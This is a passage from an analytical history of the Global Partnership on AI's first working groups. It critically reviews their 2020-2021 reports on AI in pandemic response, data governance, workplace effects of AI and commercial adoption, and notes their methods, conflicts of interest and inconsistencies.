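- They practised open science by using or sharing open data, methods and results.
- They used AI to speed up work that a pandemic overloads, such as reviewing papers or reading scans.
- They brought together different disciplines and sectors.
- Others could adapt their methods for later pandemics.

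These factors are plausible, but the study cannot show that they caused success, because the analysts looked closely only at initiatives they had already judged promising. Some of those initiatives did not fit the pattern. For example, Causaly, which uses AI to search biomedical papers, did not share its full dataset because it built commercial products on the data.

The evidence on obstacles is better, since much of it came from the people running the projects. Developers of software that reads CT scans said they needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration each time they retrained it on new data, and that approval could take a month. Privacy rules also differed between countries. Good data were scarce, and the scans came mostly from the United States and Europe, so the software might misdiagnose patients elsewhere. Trust was another obstacle. COVI, a contact-tracing app from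 Mila, estimated each user's risk of infection and needed more sensitive data than most such apps, so fewer people accepted it. In Mexico, the developers of another scan-reading tool could not persuade local hospitals that it would save doctors work.

The Future Society recommended that the subgroup help to develop a global framework for health data, support a central portal for pandemic research, work on public acceptance of AI tools and vaccines, and set up task forces with the other working groups to carry all this out. GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) describes how the members then rated these recommendations and 17 more detailed ones from 1 ("strongly disapproved") to 5 ("strongly approved"). They had 48 hours. Thirteen of the 21 had answered by 27 November, although an earlier page of the same report gives the number as twelve. The subgroup made three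 of the detailed proposals its priorities:

- work with other GPAI groups on the health data framework
- raise public awareness of how AI applications such as contact-tracing apps work and handle data
- consider ways to give direct support to initiatives that could bring quick relief

The portal was not among them. The study had warned, in its entry on an existing portal, that several platforms were meant to do the same job.

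The second priority assumes that mistrust comes from poor explanation. The subgroup also thought that insisting on privacy led to "missed opportunities" in using health data. But in COVI's case, people may have understood what the app collected and decided not to hand it over. The analysts could not settle this because they had surveyed and interviewed project leaders and experts, not the public.

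### Two months of desk research

Both studies took about two months and relied heavily on websites and news coverage. The Future Society did not present either catalogue as complete, and it acknowledged that both were more likely to include well-known initiatives and those in languages its team could read. New Zealand was among the best-represented countries in the pandemic catalogue, partly because of who sat on the subgroup. The haste also left inconsistencies. The analysts wrote that the catalogue contained very few Chinese initiatives, but a page later they listed China among the countries with the most. They excluded some projects for using methods that arguably did not count as AI, such as Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates outcomes by running a model many times with random inputs. However, they shortlisted a mask-wearing study that used this method.

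Several people involved in the studies had ties to shortlisted projects. Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society was research director for both studies and also sat on GPAI's Data Governance group. Each shortlist included a project that The Future Society had helped to create: Project AIMS, which uses AI to check company statements on modern slavery, and CAIAC, a platform for organising information about the pandemic. The studies disclose its part in both. Members of the expert groups had similar ties. Francesca Rossi of IBM helped to supervise the study that shortlisted an IBM toolkit, and Joanna Shields sat on the pandemic subgroup while BenevolentAI, the company she ran, was on its shortlist.

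None of this shows favouritism. The field was small, the experts were there because they worked in it, and a place on a shortlist brought no money. The Future Society won both contracts in open competition, and the co-chairs of both groups wrote that it had acted independently while consulting their members. However, the chapters on method do not specify who should score a project in which an assessor or group member had a stake. This omission mattered more a year later, when GPAI began using a shortlist to find partners.

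### What the plans had produced by November 2021

By the Paris summit, the pandemic subgroup had taken on two projects, according to GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021). The first, which Oh and Bengio led jointly with the Responsible AI group, produced a roadmap for using AI in drug discovery. The roadmap called on governments to fund open academic research in areas where companies had too little commercial interest, such as new antibiotics, and to offer incentives for clinical trials that companies would not otherwise pay for. It also proposed a permanent non-profit organisation to coordinate this work across countries.

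For the second project, the subgroup hired The Future Society again to build a new catalogue. It covered 66 AI systems, of which the subgroup shortlisted 26 and selected 11 as possible partners. A year after making direct support a priority, the members were still choosing whom to support, and they planned to narrow the 11 to between one and three in 2022. Neither the health data framework nor public awareness had become a project of its own, although several members of the Data Governance group advised on drug discovery.

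GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI* lists two other reports that the group published for the Paris summit. One gave governments recommendations on AI and climate change. The other proposed a method for studying how social media recommender systems affect their users. The list for 2021 has nothing on education or on certifying and auditing AI systems, the subjects of the other two committees.

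The group was still roughly on schedule. The OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* sets out a three-year plan to define the issues in 2021, study them in more depth in 2022, and form partnerships and put the work into practice in 2023. That pace was reasonable for work on climate or social media, but slow for a response to COVID-19.

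## The first reports on data, work and commercial use

The other three working groups also had only a few months to prepare for the summit, and their reports look rushed. Each has a disclaimer that mistakenly attributes it to the Responsible AI group. The Data Governance group made the most progress, with a framework for data governance and a commissioned study. The Future of Work group collected cases from real workplaces, and the Innovation and Commercialization group mostly listed problems and possible remedies.

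### Three settings for data

The Data Governance group had 27 members, including one from South Africa and one from Ghana whom UNESCO had recommended. Its chairs were Jeni Tennison of Britain's Open Data Institute and Maja Bogataj Jančič of the Intellectual Property Institute in Slovenia. According to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020), the members first met on 24 July 2020 and agreed to produce a framework that would define their terms and set out their later work. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna and president of the European Law Institute, led the writing. The group published a trial version on 3 November and gave the public two weeks to comment.

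Wendehorst (2020), in *A Framework Paper for GPAI's work on Data Governance*, began from the idea that good data governance depends on what people use the data for. She judged training and testing data mainly by the system developers build with it, so accuracy has little value of its own. For example, accurate records of whom a company promoted over several decades are excellent for detecting discrimination but bad for training software to make personnel decisions, because the software would learn the same bias. Developers must also respect the rights of the people and firms the data came from.

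Once a system is in use, it takes input data, such as a loan application, and produces output data, such as a credit score. In this setting, the rights of the person concerned come first, and the data need to be accurate and complete. Wendehorst's third setting was the wider data ecosystem, in which organisations store, share, sell and delete data. It raises questions such as who can get access, how much market power data holders gain, whether those who helped generate the data receive a fair share of the benefits, and how much energy all this uses.

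Her example was credit scoring. People may care little if a bank uses their data to train a model that scores others, but they care very much when the bank uses the same data to calculate their own score. For gender bias, the training data matter. If most of the borrowers in those data are men, the model may learn too little about which women repay their loans, and misjudge women who apply later. Women who apply in a month when most applicants are men are not disadvantaged by that, because the finished model scores each application separately. They do need the bank to have their income and debts right.

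This distinction is harder to maintain over time. Wendehorst noted that output data can become training data. If the bank retrains its model on this month's applicants, the shortage of women among them starts to matter. She also offered no evidence that people care little about training. Elsewhere in the paper, she pointed out that one person's decision to share data can let others infer things about someone else. Members of a group that lenders have treated badly may therefore have good reason to care about a model that never scores them personally.

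Her most debatable example was software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. She suggested that one reliable way to avoid discrimination may be to sort the training data by criteria such as skin colour and train the system separately on each set. This could help if the same fact, such as a previous arrest, predicts different things in different groups. But two people with identical records could then receive different scores because of their race, which many people would also call discrimination.

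### Principles and the charge of "data colonialism"

Wendehorst also reviewed data governance principles from around the world and sorted them into groups, each with an acronym:

| Group | What it asks for | How widely accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Decisions that are lawful and ethical, follow a careful assessment and involve everyone concerned | Broad agreement |
| TASQ | Transparency, accountability, safety and security, and data of a quality that suits the task | Broad agreement |
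| FAIR | Data that others can find, access, combine with other data and reuse | Recognised worldwide, but criticised as one-sided |
| CROP | Ways of sharing data, such as contracts, rights to move data elsewhere, and open data, mostly in the public interest | Under discussion, with the same criticism |
| CARE | Benefits for the indigenous peoples and communities from which data came, and control by them | Proposed as an answer to that criticism |
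| QRES | Attention to quality, resources, ecological footprint and sustainability, instead of collecting as much data as possible | A recent and growing concern |

LEAP and TASQ attract agreement partly because they are so general. The main dispute is over data sharing. Data that are easy to find and reuse are most useful to those with the computers and engineers to exploit them, and both are concentrated in a few countries and companies. A community in the Global South could supply data for free and then have to pay for the products that others build with them. Wendehorst called this "data colonialism", a term from a document by India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

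Openness and local control do not always conflict, since a community can list its data in a public catalogue and store them in a standard format while still deciding who may use them. The conflict becomes serious when research depends on pooling data from many communities and some refuse, or when members of a community disagree about who should decide for them. Wendehorst described the conflict without settling it, which was reasonable in a paper meant to guide later work.

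### Why nobody simply owns data

The legal part of the framework explains how several kinds of rights can apply to the same data. Copyright protects the creative elements of a scientific article but not the information in it. It can still restrict AI developers, since mining articles for information may involve copying them whole. EU law also protects databases themselves, trade secrets law may cover data that a company keeps secret, and data protection law gives people rights over data about them. Wendehorst thought it inadvisable to add a general right of data ownership. Many people can use the same data at the same time without excluding one another.

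The alternative she described was a set of rights for everyone who helped to generate the data. These might include rights to obtain the data, move them elsewhere, correct them, make someone stop using them, or receive a share of the profits. For example, the driver and the manufacturer of an internet-connected car can both claim to have produced its data, and a rule of ownership would have to favor one of them. Under the alternative, the driver could get a copy, perhaps for an independent garage, while the manufacturer continued to use the data. The strength of the driver's claim would depend on how much the driver had contributed and on others' legitimate interests.

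Wendehorst saw a global trend towards such rights, but it may have been more European than global. The three sources she cited were the European Commission, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, and a joint project of the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, of which she was president.

The framework ends with a roadmap that divides the group's future work into technical, legal and organisational approaches. The technical work would cover methods such as federated learning, in which developers send a model to each place that holds data and collect only what the model has learned. The legal work would review relevant law, including intellectual property, data protection and human rights. The organisational work would look at bodies such as data trusts and cooperatives, which manage data on behalf of others. Wendehorst insisted that the group should link the three approaches.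 Most practical projects would need all of them. For example, hospitals that want to train a shared model without handing over patients' records need suitable software, legal permission and someone to run the scheme.

### What the lack of data does

The group's second product was the study of data in AI that it had put out to tender. It chose the Digital Curation Centre and the School of Informatics at the University of Edinburgh, together with the consultancy Trilateral Research, to carry out the study. They reviewed the literature, held three workshops with experts and delivered GPAI's *The Role of Data in AI* (2020) ten weeks after starting.

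The Edinburgh team examined three fields in which poor data cause harm. In speech technology, the main problem is that the data do not exist. A natural-sounding synthetic voice needed at least 30 hours of recordings, and speech recognition needed at least 300. According to an estimate from 2000, gathering the data for one language could cost $80,000. Speakers of many smaller languages therefore had to use these services in another language or do without them.

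During the pandemic, useful data often existed but were hard to reach or combine. Drug companies and university laboratories kept chemical data to themselves, and hospital records left out people who never saw a doctor. In criminal justice, the team worried that the records were misleading, a problem that collecting more of them would not solve. American studies had found that police arrested Black and Latino people more often because of bias in law enforcement, and that several police forces had manipulated their crime statistics, which were used to measure performance.

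The team made four recommendations to the group:

1. Develop good practice and standards for managing and documenting the data used in AI.
2. Help to create datasets in important fields, especially where nobody else is likely to invest.
3. Find ways to improve data sharing across borders, and write guidelines on the legal obstacles.
4. Study the injustices that data practices cause, including bias, environmental damage and conflicts between open data and indigenous control.

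In its own report, the group announced five recommendations but listed the same four, perhaps because the first has five parts. The more important change was to the third recommendation. The group reproduced most of it but left out the Edinburgh team's warning that privacy law, intellectual property and data sovereignty were "necessary safeguards" as well as barriers to sharing, so its version treats the three only as barriers.

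Part of the first recommendation was out of date almost at once, because it included work on the pandemic portal, which the pandemic subgroup did not make a priority. The Data Governance group planned to turn the team's ideas into short project proposals in the first half of 2021. It would favour projects that helped with data governance for AI, served the SDGs, and needed cooperation between countries and sectors. It had no budget for the projects and hoped that GPAI's members and other partners would pay for them. It also offered to lend its experts to other groups, and later did so for the work on drug discovery.

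### Fifty-three workplaces

Forecasts of what AI would do to jobs varied widely in 2020. Researchers who asked whether machines could take over whole occupations often estimated that more than 40% of jobs were at risk. Those who looked at individual tasks expected AI to destroy about 10% of jobs and change about half. The Future of Work group decided to study what was happening in workplaces. Wilhelm Bauer of the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering in Germany and Yuko Harayama of the Japanese research institute RIKEN chaired the group, which had 27 experts from 15 countries.

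A subgroup led by the French sociologist Yann Ferguson wrote a questionnaire with five main themes:

- why the organisation introduced the AI system
- whether workers and their representatives took part in planning and designing it
- how people and the system interact
- how the designers dealt with ethical questions
- how the system affected employment, work and the organisation

Some respondents filled in the questionnaire themselves, while others answered an expert's questions. By November the group had 53 cases from eight countries, according to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020).

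Most respondents described AI as a tool that helped people make decisions or spared them tedious work. In one hospital system, software that checked eye scans for diabetic damage halved the number staff had to read. Only one respondent described a system as a way to cut jobs in the short term, but jobs sometimes disappeared indirectly. A food company that introduced a robot laid nobody off but stopped hiring temporary workers, who no longer had the skills for the redesigned job.

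The most detailed criticism came from a food warehouse where a voice system told workers which goods to collect. The company planned the system for two years without involving the works council, which represents employees. The council then forced the company to negotiate and, within three months, had blocked some functions so that workers, not the machine, set the pace. The system still cut jobs by 25%. The remaining workers were lonelier and had less use for their skills, which the respondent called "the dumbing down of the workers".

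Managers do not usually talk that way, and managers, directors and designers supplied most of the other cases. Many respondents were committed to AI and saw it as an opportunity for themselves. The group had also looked for variety rather than a representative sample. The survey therefore cannot show how often AI replaces workers or improves their jobs. Most respondents denied that their system was meant to replace anyone, but this is evidence of how people who introduce AI describe their motives, which may differ from what happens afterwards.

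The group acknowledged these limits and called its findings first observations, but some of its conclusions went too far. Its executive summary calls effective collaboration between people and AI "essential for success", although the survey included no comparison with workplaces that managed without it. The cases are more useful as evidence of what can happen and what to investigate next. For example, clients rarely asked designers about ethics, and designers seldom knew whether unions had been consulted. One supplier reported that clients sometimes wanted advice on "how to set up a project while limiting social risks".

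The group wanted at least 100 cases within the first year, and more of them from ordinary employees and their representatives. Other subgroups planned reports on training, collaboration between people and machines, bias, and working conditions, but most had got little further than outlines. The subgroup on bias had already found that GPAI's members did not share a definition of discrimination.

The group's most ambitious plan was a "living lab", where companies and researchers could see AI in use and learn from each other's experience. It would begin as a website with videos and interviews from workplaces around the world. Physical labs might follow, with robots, sensors, cameras and software that tracked how people moved between tasks on their computers. Such labs would have needed safeguards, since the group had treated employee surveillance as a possible harm in its questionnaire. By the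 summit, the subgroup had exchanged several emails about the idea but had no money or site for a physical lab.

### Commercial use and the missing solutions

The Innovation and Commercialization group had 30 experts from 15 countries. Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, scientific adviser to the French AI association Hub France IA, and Jean-François Gagné, chief executive of the Canadian company Element AI, chaired the group. Three subgroups wrote GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Groupe Report* (2020), which covers business models, the private sector and the public sector.

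The subgroup on business models described three ways to sell AI. Customers can pay for results, as when a factory pays according to how much energy the software saves. They can pay for use, as people do for electricity. Or the customer and supplier can develop a system together, with one contributing data and the other algorithms. The subgroup warned that paying for use might favour a few very large providers, and that governments would find it hard to tax payments for results when a company operated in many countries.

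The members disagreed about whether large technology companies already had too much power. Some saw the companies' hold on data, computing power and talent as a threat to innovation, while others denied that the companies behaved as monopolies. The group admitted it had not settled the question "and might never" do so. Most of the sources it cited in the companies' defence came from ITIF, the think tank whose president, Robert Atkinson, was a member of the group.

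For the private sector, the experts matched 13 challenges with 13 solutions in a grid and filled it with 14 existing initiatives. One was Singapore's 100 Experiments, in which companies develop a working AI system while training their own staff to continue the work. The grid is useful as a directory, but the group had not yet analysed whether the initiatives worked. Several also had ties to the group's own members. Soulié-Fogelman advised Hub France IA, and the heads of two other entries, Germany's appliedAI and the industry programme at AI Singapore, sat in the group.

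Kratsios would have liked much of the advice to governments. The public sector subgroup wanted them to invest in computing, data and training, and to avoid banning technologies or creating a separate layer of rules for AI. It argued that if governments require explanations for decisions made with AI, they should also require them for decisions made without it. This is fair when the decisions are otherwise alike, but decisions made with AI can be harder to explain. One respondent in the Future of Work survey, who defended the technology, said that machine learning becomes harder to explain as it becomes more complex and effective. The subgroup also asked for policy to be neutral between large and small firms, but wanted extra support for small ones.

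The group acknowledged that it had "not yet detailed the methods and solutions precisely enough". It had not examined small and medium-sized companies in detail, although they provide most jobs in many countries and most of them had not adopted AI. It left intellectual property to a fourth subgroup, which had started work with seven outside specialists but had nothing ready for the summit.

These two gaps became the group's programme. GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2021), prepared for the Paris summit, is organised around helping smaller companies adopt AI and protecting intellectual property. GPAI's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialization* lists the more specific publications that followed. In 2021 they included a report by a committee on smaller companies and an introduction to intellectual property. In November 2022 the group added a report on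 AI in farming, a preliminary study of licences for data and AI models, and guidelines on collecting publicly accessible data from the web. The Edinburgh team had identified such collection as a legal and ethical problem two years earlier, when it looked at how developers gathered recordings for speech technology.
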